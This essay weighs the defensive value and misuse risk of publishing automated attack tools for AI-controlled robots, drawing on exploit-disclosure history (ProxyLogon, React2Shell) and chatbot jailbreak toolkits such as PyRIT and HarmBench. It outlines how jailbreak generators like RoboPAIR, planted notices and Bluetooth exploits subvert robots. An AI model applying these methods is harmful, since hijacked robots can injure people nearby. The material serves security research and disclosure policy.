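# Publishing automated attack tools for robots: defensive value and misuse risk

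## What these tools are and what publishing one involves

Physical AI is artificial intelligence whose outputs move a machine, such as a warehouse arm, robot dog, humanoid, drone or car. These systems fail in ways their makers did not foresee, and researchers write software that looks for the failures automatically. Many of them publish it. A manufacturer can then use the software to find and repair faults in its own robot, but anyone else can use it to find faults to exploit in robots that work among people. Computer security researchers have argued for decades over whether to publish such tools, how much to release and to whom, and most of the terms used to discuss the question for robots come from their field.

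### Inside an AI-controlled robot

*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot safety, divides a robot into four layers. The lowest layer consists of the sensors, motors and power supply. The second contains the operating system and the middleware that carries messages between the robot's programs. The third handles perception, planning and control, and the fourth consists of cloud services, software updates and training data.

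The AI is mostly in the third layer and comes in two main designs. One is the LLM planner, a large language model (the technology behind chatbots) that controls a robot by choosing among preset actions. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) reports 24 such actions in the Go2, a robot dog from the Chinese maker Unitree. The owner speaks a request, the language model writes a few lines of code that string some of the actions together, and conventional control software works out how to move the legs.

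A vision-language-action model (VLA) works at a lower level than a language model. *MANGO* (2026), a paper on automated testing of VLAs, describes how at each control step the VLA receives camera images, an instruction in ordinary language and the robot's physical state, and predicts a short run of movements called an action chunk. The robot moves, the cameras capture the new scene, and the cycle repeats. The review *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) also distinguishes the two kinds of model by their output. Language models produce sub-goals, symbolic plans and code, while VLAs produce motor commands and hand positions. In both cases, a low-level controller drives the motors. A robot policy is the learned model that turns what the robot senses and is told into actions.

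Newer systems use both designs at once. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's July 2026 release, in which a reasoning model talks to people and plans tasks lasting several minutes, while a VLA carries out the movements. A third model, a smaller VLA, runs on the robot without a network connection.

*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), a study of Unitree's G1 humanoid, divides the product into cloud services, a phone app with other outside interfaces, and the robot itself. The app and the cloud, which a buyer would call setup, can offer a route to the motors that bypasses the AI model, so someone who takes over that route does not have to manipulate the model.

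### Where attacks enter

*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by the first boundary an attacker crosses and identifies twelve such boundaries. Someone who speaks a cleverly worded request uses the channel meant for the owner's instructions. An attacker can also use the robot's surroundings by taping a printed notice to a wall, which the camera reads correctly but the model wrongly treats as an order. A printed pattern that makes the camera system misperceive an object attacks perception instead and needs a different defence. Poisoned training data gets in before the robot leaves the factory. An intruder in the network or the cloud service may never interact with the model.

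One product can be weak at several of these points. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025) reported flaws in the Go2's AI module, its local relay for control commands, and the cloud system that links a robot to its owner's account.

Researchers have studied attacks on some parts of a robot far more than others. Of the 58 attacks that Liu and colleagues catalogued up to August 2026, 29 involved perception and 29 involved the interface where a plan becomes an executable action, with some attacks counted under both. Two involved the robot's memory or the documents it retrieves. Liu and colleagues warn against treating these counts as a measure of danger, since they reflect what researchers chose to study.

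Even an attacker who gains access may fail to make the robot act as intended. A malicious instruction works only if the model accepts it, the planner produces a plan that fits it, and the robot can carry out that plan. Collision avoidance may block the movement, or the robot may lack the skill. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that succeed. Liu and colleagues point out that a study overstates the physical risk if it counts every failure to refuse as a success.

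### Harnesses, jailbreak generators and exploits

People say "attack tool" for programs that do quite different jobs.

A red-team harness automatically searches for inputs or scenes in which a system fails, and scores the results. In simulation, it might move the objects on a table, change the lighting or reword the instruction thousands of times, and record when the robot arm drops something. This is useful even if there is no attacker. Much of the work is deciding what counts as a failure, which *MANGO* automates for VLAs.

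A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training should make it refuse, and a jailbreak generator produces many such inputs. Robey and colleagues built a generator called RoboPAIR for robots with LLM planners, and its output is a sentence someone can say to a robot. In each round, one language model proposes prompts and others grade the robot's replies.

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw to gain access or control. Security researchers write exploits as proofs of concept (PoCs) to show that a flaw is real, and a PoC can do anything from causing a harmless crash to taking full control of the machine. UniPwn, a published exploit for Unitree robots, gains access through the Bluetooth setup and does not involve the AI model.

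A harness and a jailbreak generator differ little. Both run a search and keep the highest-scoring results, and a harness set to look for collisions with people will return a list of ways to cause them. Exploits are more distinct, mainly because of how they are repaired. A maker can usually remove a coding error with one update, which stops the exploit on every robot that installs it. A jailbreak generator relies on a general tendency of language models. The maker can block the prompts it has seen, retrain the model or add a guardrail (a separate check that blocks or rewrites unsafe plans before the robot carries them out), but anyone with the generator can run it again on the repaired system.

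### Degrees of release

"Publishing the tool" can mean a good deal less than putting the tool online. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, distinguish basic insights, detailed results, code, datasets, trained models and easy-to-use tools. For robots the scale looks roughly like this:

| What comes out | What readers get | What an attacker still has to do |
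|---|---|---|
| Bare finding | News that a robot has a certain weakness | Find the weakness again |
| Description of the method | An account of how the search or attack works | Write the software |
| Data of successful attacks | Inputs that worked, and on which system | Reach a similar robot before its maker changes the model |
| Code | The program that finds such inputs | Set it up and adapt it to the target |
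| Working exploit | Code that takes control of a named product | Get within radio or network range |
| Maintained toolkit | Packaged tools, instructions, updates for new models | Pick a target |

The rows are not strictly ordered from safe to dangerous. A list of spoken sentences that worked last month takes no technical skill to use, so a vandal can use it more easily than a code repository. The list also becomes outdated sooner, whereas the code can produce a new one.

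How much each step helps someone depends on what they could already do. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps people who are skilled enough to apply a piece of knowledge but unable to discover it themselves. Packaging the attack extends that help to less skilled people. The security specialist Schneier (2000) made this point in the newsletter *Crypto-Gram* about a flaw in the encryption program PGP. Its vendor had called the attack too esoteric for anyone without specialised knowledge, and Schneier replied that one specialist could put it in a point-and-click program for everybody else.

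Defenders need detail too, but a robot's maker can receive a proof of concept privately. The case for public detail therefore depends on the needs of rival makers whose products share the flaw, academics who build guardrails, and owners who want to check a robot before letting it near the public.

### Full disclosure, coordinated disclosure and restricted release

Disputes over publication tend to be about timing, detail and audience, according to *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has long mediated between researchers and vendors. The table above covers detail, and the standard terms deal mostly with timing and audience.

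Full disclosure means publishing all details at once, whether or not a fix exists. According to CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, the vendor typically gets less than a day's notice or none at all. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix or a deadline. The two sides negotiate the date, and if they cannot agree, the case may end in full disclosure. AI researchers often call coordinated disclosure "responsible disclosure". CERT/CC avoids that phrase because vendors and finders disagree about whether it is irresponsible to publish without a patch or to leave a flaw unpatched.

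Deadlines exist because keeping a flaw secret also carries risk. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a July guide from the US agency CISA and the Japanese, Dutch and British cybersecurity authorities, warns that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk, since attackers may find the flaw independently, and that embargoes with many participants are more likely to leak.

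Restricted release gives a tool or finding to vetted people only, or to them first. In a recent example involving chatbots, MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, tested eight downloadable language models against known jailbreaks. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) reported in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one. They published the methods and aggregate scores but withheld the prompts, templates and code, and kept the underlying evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. A developer outside the arrangement can therefore read the scores but cannot rerun the attacks that produced them.

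A developer who restricts access to an attack tool can still publish it later, but can't withdraw the code once strangers have copied it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make the same point about opening a closed AI model in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

Coordinated disclosure suits exploits much better than jailbreak generators, because it assumes that a vendor can patch the flaw and that the researcher can publish once the patch is out. A jailbreak generator may work on products from a dozen makers, none of whom can end the problem with a patch, so an author who waits for a fix may wait forever. Robey and colleagues sent their findings to the robot makers and leading AI companies before publishing. This gave the companies useful warning, but a warning does not fix the vulnerability.

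Shevlane and Dafoe had a similar worry about AI research in general. They thought disclosing software flaws often helps defenders because patches can be developed in weeks, fix the flaw completely and spread over the internet. They contrasted this with a 2003 publication that showed how to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the lock system. Robots fall between these cases because many can be updated over the air, but an update cannot add a missing sensor or emergency stop.

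### The tradeoff as arithmetic

A release does harm only to the extent that it changes what attackers do. Its marginal uplift is the ability it gives attackers beyond what they could do without it, which is small if the same method already circulates. The argument that publishing makes no difference because somebody else will publish soon deserves suspicion, since every group in a field can make it at once. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

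Publishing an attack tool can help attackers, but it may also lead to a faster repair. Schneier called the period of danger a "window of exposure" and pictured it as the area under a curve of danger over time. The curve's shape depends on how many people can exploit the flaw and how quickly it is repaired. Secrecy is meant to keep the danger low, while publication is meant to end it sooner. Either approach can fail, since someone else may find and publish the flaw, or the vendor may ignore the publication.

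If the curve is flat, the area is a rectangle:

expected attacks = monthly attack rate × exposure window in months

The expected harm per robot is the attack rate times the exposure window times the harm per attack. The attack rate is the number of successful attacks per robot per month, and the exposure window is the time from when attackers can first use a flaw until it is repaired on robots in use. In an invented example, attackers succeed against a given robot at a rate of 1% a month without a release, and the flaw stays open for a year. A release triples the rate.

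| Invented case | Monthly rate | Months exposed | Expected attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 1% | 12 | 0.12 |
| Release, fix after 2 months | 3% | 2 | 0.06 |
| Release, fix after 4 months | 3% | 4 | 0.12 |
| Release, no fix within the 12 months | 3% | 12 | 0.36 |

By this measure, publishing a tool reduces harm only if it shortens the time to a fix by a larger factor than it raises the rate of attacks. If the rate triples, the fix has to arrive in less than a third of the time it would otherwise have taken. If publication also doubled the harm of each attack, the fix would have to arrive in under two months instead of under four.

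Owners also have to install the fix. Suppose the maker ships one after two months and half the owners never install it. The average is then half of 0.06 plus half of 0.36, or 0.21, which is worse than the 0.12 with no release. In this example, 80% of the robots must get the two-month fix to bring the average back to 0.12. Exposure is therefore hard to judge from a patch announcement without knowing how many robots have the patch installed.

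The formula counts a robot that freezes in a corridor and one that knocks a person down the stairs as one attack each, and its single average for harm hides the rare severe case. The rate also doesn't reflect who is attacked. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separates uplift into a higher chance of success, a larger number of attacks, and the ability to attack more valuable, better defended victims. The first two raise the monthly rate, while the third can make the harm much worse even if the rate stays the same.

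An estimate over a twelve-month window also omits lessons for later products, which favour publication. Robey, in *Jailbreaking your friendly, garden-variety, bomb-carrying robot dog*, argues that robust defences require strong attacks to test them on. If that is right, a release can make the next generation of robots safer even if it does nothing for those now on sale. Nobody can add that benefit to the estimate with any confidence, but leaving it at zero is also a guess.

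The hardest gap to fill is whether attackers already knew about the flaw. Schneier observed that the period between a flaw's discovery and its announcement may carry enormous risk or none, depending on who has found it. If some attackers were already using the flaw in the example, the true rate without a release might be 2% rather than 1%. If the rate after release stayed at 3%, the break-even point would move from four months to eight. If nobody knew about the flaw and nobody would have found it, the rate without a release is zero, and no repair is fast enough to make publication worthwhile on this count.

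## Exploit code for ordinary software: the ProxyLogon dispute and the measurements

In March 2021, a researcher published code on GitHub for breaking into Exchange, Microsoft's email server software, while attackers were already breaking into Exchange servers on a huge scale. GitHub, a code-sharing site owned by Microsoft, took the code down within hours. The dispute that followed covered most of what people still disagree about when someone publishes a working exploit. The events have unusually precise dates, so some of each side's claims can be checked.

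### ProxyLogon

Researchers use the name ProxyLogon for four Exchange flaws and the code that exploits them. According to the timeline in KrebsOnSecurity (2021), a security news site, the testing firm DEVCORE alerted Microsoft on 5 January, and the security firm Volexity noticed attackers using the flaws a day later. Microsoft planned to release patches on 9 March, but moved the release to 2 March after the attackers went from picking targets to scanning the whole internet in the last days of February. By 5 March, intruders had left backdoors in at least 30,000 American organisations and hundreds of thousands worldwide.

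On 10 March Nguyen Jang, an independent researcher in Vietnam, posted a proof-of-concept exploit on GitHub that combined two of the flaws. A day earlier Microsoft had counted 100,000 unpatched servers out of 400,000. Vice's *Researcher Publishes Code to Exploit Microsoft Exchange Vulnerabilities on Github* reported that the code needed some changes before it would run and that Jang wanted to give owners a last chance to patch. GitHub removed the code, saying that attackers were actively exploiting a recently disclosed flaw, and Jang had no objection.

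Many others objected to the removal. Dave Kennedy, founder of the security firm TrustedSec, protested that Microsoft had removed a researcher's code targeting its own product even though a patch already existed. Packet Storm's *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit Code For Exchange Vulnerabilities* (2021) recorded that some researchers alleged a double standard, because GitHub hosted exploits for patched flaws in other companies' software. Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at Kryptos Logic, replied that GitHub had also removed code targeting other companies' software, and that more than 50,000 Exchange servers were still unpatched. The security company Tenable complained in *GitHub's Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* that the removal kept defenders from analysing the code while attackers continued their attacks. Copies remained on archive sites, so anyone determined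 to find the code still could.

Radware, a company that sells protection against network attacks, argued in Help Net Security's *Is it OK to publish PoC exploits for vulnerabilities and patches?* (2021) that Jang's code did harm. Radware listed three criminal campaigns from March 2021 and wrote that four of the ten advanced hacking groups involved had emerged only after the code came out. The dates fit this argument poorly. Radware itself puts the first campaign, the DearCry ransomware, on 9 March, which the KrebsOnSecurity timeline shows was a day before Jang posted the code. On the day of the post, the security company ESET reported in *Exchange servers under siege from at least 10 APT groups* (2021) that more than ten such groups were already at work. The other two campaigns began on 12 and 19 March and could have used Jang's code, but Radware offered no evidence that they had.

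Jang hoped to make owners patch faster, and that effect is no easier to confirm. If all 400,000 servers started out vulnerable, owners patched about 43,000 a day in the first week. Between 9 and 12 March the number of unpatched servers fell from 100,000 to 82,000, or 6,000 a day. Radware's estimate of 25,000 at the end of the month implies about 3,000 a day after that. The figures show no rush to patch, but they can't exclude a small effect, because attentive owners patch first and some slowdown was likely whatever Jang did.

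GitHub then rewrote its rules. An April draft separated "actively harmful content" from "at-rest code" that supports research, and SecurityWeek reported that the security community was unhappy with it. GitHub announced the final version in *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021). This version explicitly permits exploit code that has both defensive and offensive uses. GitHub assumes that people post such code in good faith and lets them appeal if it restricts the code.

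Under its current rules, GitHub restricts this kind of code only in rare cases of very widespread abuse, when an ongoing attack uses the site itself to deliver the exploit. It then normally puts the code behind a login, removes it only as a last resort, and doesn't try to purge copies. The 2021 removal would be hard to justify under these rules, because GitHub said that attackers were exploiting the flaw but never claimed that they were getting the code from GitHub. The rules allow a researcher to store an exploit for a robot on the site, but they prohibit anyone from using the site to carry out an attack with it, and they list physical damage among the prohibited harms.

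### How the 90-day deadline came about

*A Note on Security Disclosures* (USENIX, 2000), by security engineer Brian Martin, describes how full disclosure began. Vendors had a habit of ignoring reports and a notoriously bad record of dealing with flaws, so people who found flaws published all the details, sometimes with working code, to shame vendors into fixing them. The alternative was a general warning from a body such as CERT, which was often too vague to help administrators protect themselves. By 2000, some security professionals had begun to attack full disclosure openly. They complained that publishing an exploit puts pressure on the vendor to release a patch, but nothing forces anyone to install it.

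A deadline gives the vendor time to fix a flaw while keeping the threat of publication. According to JKU Linz's post *Disclosing Proof-of-Concept (PoC) Exploits for Vulnerabilities*, written from a defender's point of view, 90 days has become a workable compromise for software flaws in most cases, with exceptions as short as seven days. In 2021, Project Zero, Google's team for finding software flaws, added 30 days so that owners could install a patch before the full details came out. Kenna Security welcomed the change in *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021) and urged other researchers to copy it.

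None of this binds anyone who didn't agree to it. Also in March 2021, the network equipment maker F5 announced a patch and withheld the details to give customers time to install it, as advocates of delay recommend. Within five days, researchers had worked backwards from the patch to the flaw and published exploits. Within three more days, Radware saw mass scanning for vulnerable F5 devices.

### What working code gives each side

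Testing is a better reason to publish working code than proving that a flaw exists, since a vendor can receive proof privately. The JKU Linz post calls a full exploit an ideal test case for checking whether a machine is still vulnerable and whether a later software change has brought the flaw back. Code that only crashes the target is much harder to test with than code that does something visible and repeatable. Many people who build defences couldn't write the exploit themselves, even from a detailed description, and the post's author admits to being one of them. A successful exploit shows that the flaw is there, but a failed one doesn't rule it out, because some other protection may have blocked the exploit.

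Opponents reply that defenders can have most of this without the exploit. Matt Graeber, of the security firm Red Canary, urged researchers to study exploits privately and publish defensive advice based on what they learn, as CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher's Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate* reported. Radware similarly recommends detection rules, scanning scripts and lists of the traces an intruder leaves. Such material would help an owner check whether a server is safe, but it is less useful to someone designing a new kind of protection, who needs to see how real exploits work and test the design against them.

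Tavis Ormandy of Project Zero accepted that attackers benefit from published tools, but he thought the benefits to professionals outweighed this because there was no way to share the tools only with professionals. However, researchers routinely share exploits privately, though it is hard to keep them private. ProxyLogon may be an example. KrebsOnSecurity notes press reports that Microsoft was investigating how an exploit DEVCORE had given it in confidence came to be used in attacks before Microsoft released the patch.

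Publishing code may also push owners to patch, and Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, defended it for that reason. Other analysts pointed out that some small organisations don't have the staff to patch quickly, even when they are alarmed.

The main objection to publishing exploits is that it saves attackers work. Douglas McKee, a director at Rapid7, the company behind the widely used exploit toolkit Metasploit, answers in SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world* that capable attackers write their own exploits anyway, and that if researchers stay quiet, defenders first see the exploit in a real attack. McKee adds that defenders can now give proof-of-concept code to an AI model and get detection rules within seconds. Radware grants that governments' hackers don't need the help, but sees no reason to make the job easier for everyone else. McKee also concedes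 that people who barely understand an exploit can run it and that this makes attacks more likely, so the two companies hardly disagree about the facts. They disagree about whether more attacks by unskilled people are worse than a period in which only skilled attackers have the exploit, which is partly a question of numbers.

### The Kenna and Cyentia study

Kenna Security sells software that helps companies decide which flaws to fix first. It commissioned a report from the Cyentia Institute, a data research firm, on whether exploit code released before a patch helps or hurts defenders. An earlier report in the same series had suggested that it hurts them, and the new one was meant to test explanations for that finding.

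Cyentia's analysts studied almost 60,000 flaws that entered the public catalogue between 2017 and 2020. Scans of 13 million machines at nearly 500 organisations showed when owners had fixed the flaws. The analysts identified attacks using several intelligence sources, including detections from Fortinet security devices. They found published exploit code for 6.5% of the flaws, recorded attacks on 3.7%, and found both for 1.3%. By those figures, attackers used one in five of the flaws that had public code and about one in forty of those that didn't.

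The analysts then separated flaws whose exploit code came out before the patch from flaws whose code came out after it, and plotted how attacks built up over the next two years. When the code came first, the attacks ran an average of 98 days earlier. This number is the gap between the attack timelines of the two groups of flaws and doesn't measure defenders' response. Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start* misreads it as attackers outpacing defenders for 98 days. The gap also grows with the length of the observation period. The earlier volume covered a shorter span and found a gap of 47 days, and Kenna Security itself advises readers not to make much of the difference.

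An earlier attack might be a price worth paying if publication also brought earlier repairs or better detection. It brought neither, according to the study and to further figures in SC Media's *Publishing exploits early doesn't encourage patching or help defense, data shows*:

| | Code before patch | Patch before code |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to fix, within the first year | 63 days | 53 days |
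| Time until owners had fixed half | 112 days | 97 days |
| Fixed after 3 months | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| Fixed after 12 months | 67.8% | 70.6% |
| Median wait for a detection signature | 27 days | 4 days |

A signature is the pattern that security software uses to recognise an attack. Kenna Security suspects that signatures came later because an unplanned release disrupts cooperation between finders, vendors and security companies. If these figures reflect the effect of publishing, early release fails the break-even test set out earlier, because repairs got slightly slower.

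However, the analysts measured attacks from the date of the patch, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Suppose attackers started using two flaws on 1 June, and the first was patched on 1 May and the second on 1 July. Counted from the patch, attacks on the second flaw began two months "earlier". The second flaw is also more likely to have had exploit code out before its patch, because there was more time for someone to write it. Slow patching could therefore account for some of the 98 days even if the exploit code had no effect.

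The repair figures have a similar weakness. Repair time is measured from when the flaw enters the public catalogue, so it includes any wait for a patch. If patches came later in the group where exploit code came first, the ten extra days may just be time spent waiting for the vendor. Owners might even have installed those patches faster than usual once they had them.

Kenna Security concludes from the same figures that early publication doesn't make vendors release patches sooner. But the analysts measured how quickly customers closed flaws on their own machines, not how quickly vendors wrote fixes. The study therefore does little to weaken the oldest argument for full disclosure, that it makes reluctant vendors act.

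A separate comparison looked at the effect of public exploit code regardless of when it was released. Among flaws that attackers did use, those with public code saw nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without, across six times as many organisations. Some attacks need no special code, which might have distorted the result, so the analysts repeated the comparison using only flaws that let an outsider run programs on the target. The ratio rose to nearly 30. At least two other objections remain. Widely used software attracts both attackers and researchers who write exploits, so the two could rise together without one causing the other. The sensors also count only attacks they can identify, which is easier when a public exploit shows what to look for. A fairer test would follow the same flaw before and after its code came out. Still, the gap is so large that it would be surprising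 if public code accounted for none of it.

Help Net Security and Computer Weekly's *Publishing exploit code does more harm than good, says report* both wrote that exploit code comes out before the patch about one-third of the time. The full report does not include that figure. It does put the proportion of exploited flaws that have public code at about a third (1.3 out of 3.7), and the press figure may be a garbled version of that. It is unclear from this study how often code precedes a patch.

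Kenna also has a commercial interest in the study's practical lesson, because it sells help with tracking exploit code and fixing the affected flaws first. The company supplied the data, which come from its own customers, and organisations that pay for help with patching probably patch better than most. But the study describes its method openly enough for others to criticise it, and nothing in it looks rigged.

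The results about vendors may apply best to robots. Customers took about 22 days to fix half of the flaws in their Google and Microsoft products, and about 900 days for Linux and SAP. For products from Siemens, which makes industrial equipment, repairs stayed ahead of attacks in only 3 of the 24 months. Kenna Security credits frequent automatic updates for the good results and notes that industrial technology is generally harder to update. A robot maker that leaves updates to its customers should expect results closer to those of Siemens than those of Google.

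### Evidence from outside Kenna

Independent measurements are scarce, and one of the more useful is more than twenty years old. In his USENIX magazine article, Martin used an archive of vandalised web pages to compare daily defacements in the 14 days before and the 28 days after each of eight exploit releases between January 1999 and August 2000. Defacements tended to rise after a release. In several cases the large increase came only weeks later, apparently because the first version of the exploit was hard to run and people then posted better ones.

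Martin also noticed attackers changing targets, which Kenna's totals can't show. After two exploits for Linux systems came out in the summer of 2000, defacements of Linux machines rose steeply while those of Windows machines fell. Groups known for attacking Windows had switched to Linux. A general increase in vandalism would have raised both, so this is fairly good evidence that the published code changed what attackers did. Counting attacks on one product therefore overstates the total harm from publication, since some of the vandals would otherwise have attacked other systems.

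Even so, Martin refused to conclude that publishing was wrong. Vandals want people to see their work, so their defacements are easy to count. Hackers with an unpublished exploit stay quiet, and such exploits could circulate privately for up to a year. Martin thought a dozen people secretly using one for that long could do far more damage than a few dozen defacements, and no archive would record the damage.

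### What the people who write exploits say

Both data sets record what happened after code was released but contain little about why anyone released it. In *Oh, what people would do with my knife?*, Al Alsadi, Kustosch and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who write PoCs, including penetration testers, consultants and independent researchers from five continents. Most interviews lasted 45 to 60 minutes. The team checked many of the accounts against public vulnerability records or had participants demonstrate their code on screen, but for people bound by confidentiality agreements it could only judge whether the account was internally consistent.

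The interviewees didn't agree on what a PoC is. One counted only automated code that anyone could run with the same result. Another, whose ideal was a program that needs only the target's network address to take complete control, said that writing such weaponised code was the most fun. Al Alsadi and colleagues point out that pride in craftsmanship makes an exploit convincing but also more dangerous when other people use it.

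How the vendor behaved had the most influence on what people chose to publish. One participant reported flaws in some smart lights, and the maker said it wasn't interested. Another reported a flaw to Microsoft, heard nothing useful, put the script on the web and saw a patch arrive three days later. The Kenna study could not have captured an episode like that. But the story comes only from the participant, whom it flatters, and Microsoft may already have been working on the patch. A cooperative vendor had the opposite effect. The participant who reported the smart lights advised against mentioning a 90-day deadline in the first message, because it sounds like a threat and brings in the lawyers.

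Several interviewees had ways of limiting misuse. One publishes only after a patch has been out for a few months, and another holds weaponised code back for a year or two. A third gives full details only to the national coordination centre. Some try to make the code less disruptive, so that it shows the flaw without crashing the system. A participant who rarely gives complete code to anyone, even vendors, had heard of people submitting an exploit in confidence and finding it online a few days later. If that happens often, coordinated disclosure is less confidential than its supporters assume, and withholding the working part of an exploit from the vendor is a reasonable precaution, though it makes the vendor's job harder.

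Many interviewees also coped with misuse they couldn't prevent by placing responsibility on whoever uses the exploit, which Al Alsadi and colleagues call externalising responsibility. The paper's title comes from a participant who compared an exploit to a knife, which can feed a family or kill somebody. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because an exploit may be published while attacks are already under way, and its author chooses when to release it and how complete to make it. The argument didn't comfort everyone. One interviewee stepped back from the work after a full exploit they had helped write got into the wrong hands and harmed several organisations.

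We can't tell from sixteen volunteers, all of them men, how common any of this is, and people tend to describe their own ethics generously. One participant admitted that he had sold exploits and had kept quiet about a Facebook flaw for two months because it was useful to him. Interviews also can't establish the paper's claim that vendor responsiveness is the "primary determinant" of disclosure decisions. Its first recommendation, that vendors acknowledge every report within 48 hours and give the finder a named technical contact, is still worth following because it takes little effort.

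### React2Shell and the time left to decide

A finder's plan to wait months before publishing exploit code works only if nobody else produces the code sooner. React2Shell, a flaw in the server part of the popular web software React, became public on 3 December 2025. It let an outsider run code on a server without logging in.

Attackers started the same day. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, recorded scanning and attempted exploitation within hours (*React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief*, 2025). Paganini (2025) reported in *AWS* that Amazon's cloud security team saw several China-linked groups exploiting the flaw in the same period.

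Hardly anyone had a working public exploit at that point. VulnCheck (2025), a firm that reviews exploits by hand for its database, found that the first wave was almost entirely useless code written by AI. On the afternoon of 4 December, a researcher using the name maple3142 posted a PoC that worked, and development of real exploits then increased quickly. By noon on 10 December, VulnCheck had accepted 128 exploits from GitHub and rejected another 127. McKee writes in SC Media that attackers using a public PoC targeted more than 50 organisations within hours.

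Both sides can find some support in this sequence. The quickest attackers didn't wait for published code, which supports McKee's point about capable groups, although some of their early attempts may have failed. But the one working PoC clearly helped everyone who had been struggling with broken ones. Its marginal uplift was that more people could now attack, much as in Martin's defacement records, except that the delay had shrunk from weeks to hours. Al Alsadi and colleagues cite a case in which attackers were using a flaw 22 minutes after its disclosure.

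Owners can't test and install a patch at that speed, so for a flaw like this, Project Zero's 30 extra days protect them only if nobody else works out the exploit. Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) records that Lachlan Davidson, who discovered React2Shell, published a proof of concept on 5 December. A working exploit by maple3142 had been available to download since the previous afternoon.

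## Jailbreak toolkits for chatbots: what open release has done

In February 2024, Microsoft released PyRIT, a toolkit that automates attacks on chatbots and other generative AI and that anyone can download. Three years earlier, GitHub, which Microsoft owns, had taken down the Exchange exploit. Microsoft (2024) said PyRIT was meant to help security professionals and engineers find risks in their systems. Universities and other companies have released similar tools, and Robey and colleagues treat them as a precedent for robots. They argue that publishing chatbot jailbreaks "directly led to" stronger chatbot defences, and that being equally open is the quickest way to defend robots.

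### What the toolkits contain

In *HarmBench*, also from February 2024, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues tried to find out which attacks and defences worked best. Earlier papers had used at least nine different test set-ups. The team found that changing the length of the chatbot's reply could by itself move an attack's measured success rate by up to 30%. Their toolkit has 510 harmful requests, code for 18 attack methods, and a language model trained to judge whether a reply complies. They trimmed details they thought might help criminals.

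Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) argued in *JailbreakBench* that many jailbreak papers could not be reproduced because the researchers had withheld their prompts, so they built a public collection of prompts that had worked, with the models' names and replies. The benchmark also includes 100 harmful requests, 100 harmless ones on the same topics (to catch defences that refuse everything), a judge and five simple defences. JailbreakBench has no standard set of attack programs, since a good attacker adapts to each defence. HarmBench's developers also released successful prompts, on 26 February 2024.

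PyRIT and garak are working tools for security teams. In *PyRIT*, Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024) describe a kit of published attack algorithms, jailbreak templates from a website called Jailbreak Chat, and scorers that grade the replies. They write that PyRIT "lowers the barrier to entry" for attacks on AI models, which they count as a benefit to security researchers, but it lowers the barrier for everyone else too. Microsoft's *PyRIT* page now offers a graphical interface and tells newcomers they don't need red-teaming experience.

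NVIDIA's garak works more like a network scanner. It runs through a list of probes, each meant to cause one kind of failure, and logs the ones that succeed. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024) described garak as focused on fixed attacks, while PyRIT used language models to write attacks and grade the results. The two have since grown more alike. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* lists more than 190 probes, including some that adapt to the target and some that test AI agents.

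OpenRT, which the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory released in January 2026, has the most attacks of the five.

| Toolkit | Attack programs | Stored prompts | Scoring | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18 methods | Harmful requests, later also successful jailbreaks | Trained judge model | Open source |
| JailbreakBench | No standard set | Successful jailbreaks and 200 test requests | General language model with a judging prompt | Open source |
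| PyRIT | Yes | Jailbreak templates | Rules or language models | MIT licence |
| garak | Yes | Fixed attack prompts | Keywords and trained classifiers | Apache 2.0 licence |
| OpenRT | 37 methods | Loads other collections, such as HarmBench | Keywords and a language model | AGPL-3.0 licence |

The project page for AI45Lab's *An Open-Source Red Teaming Framework for Multimodal LLMs* lists the AGPL, which requires anyone who runs a modified version as an online service to share their changes. None of the three named licences limits whom a user may attack.

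With all five, the user still has to choose and configure the attacks. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes an agent that takes over this work. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent assembles the attacks, runs them and writes the report.

### Whether open attacks improved defences

Developers use these tools. Microsoft's red team had used PyRIT in more than 100 operations by 2024, including tests of its Copilot products and Phi-3 models. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), also from Microsoft, credits PyRIT with a major shift away from fully manual testing. Microsoft later built PyRIT into a testing service for customers (Microsoft, 2025). Google's Gemini 1.5 team was an early user of material from JailbreakBench. Robey and colleagues list Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT models among those tested with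 PAIR, a public attack in which one language model keeps rewriting prompts until another complies.

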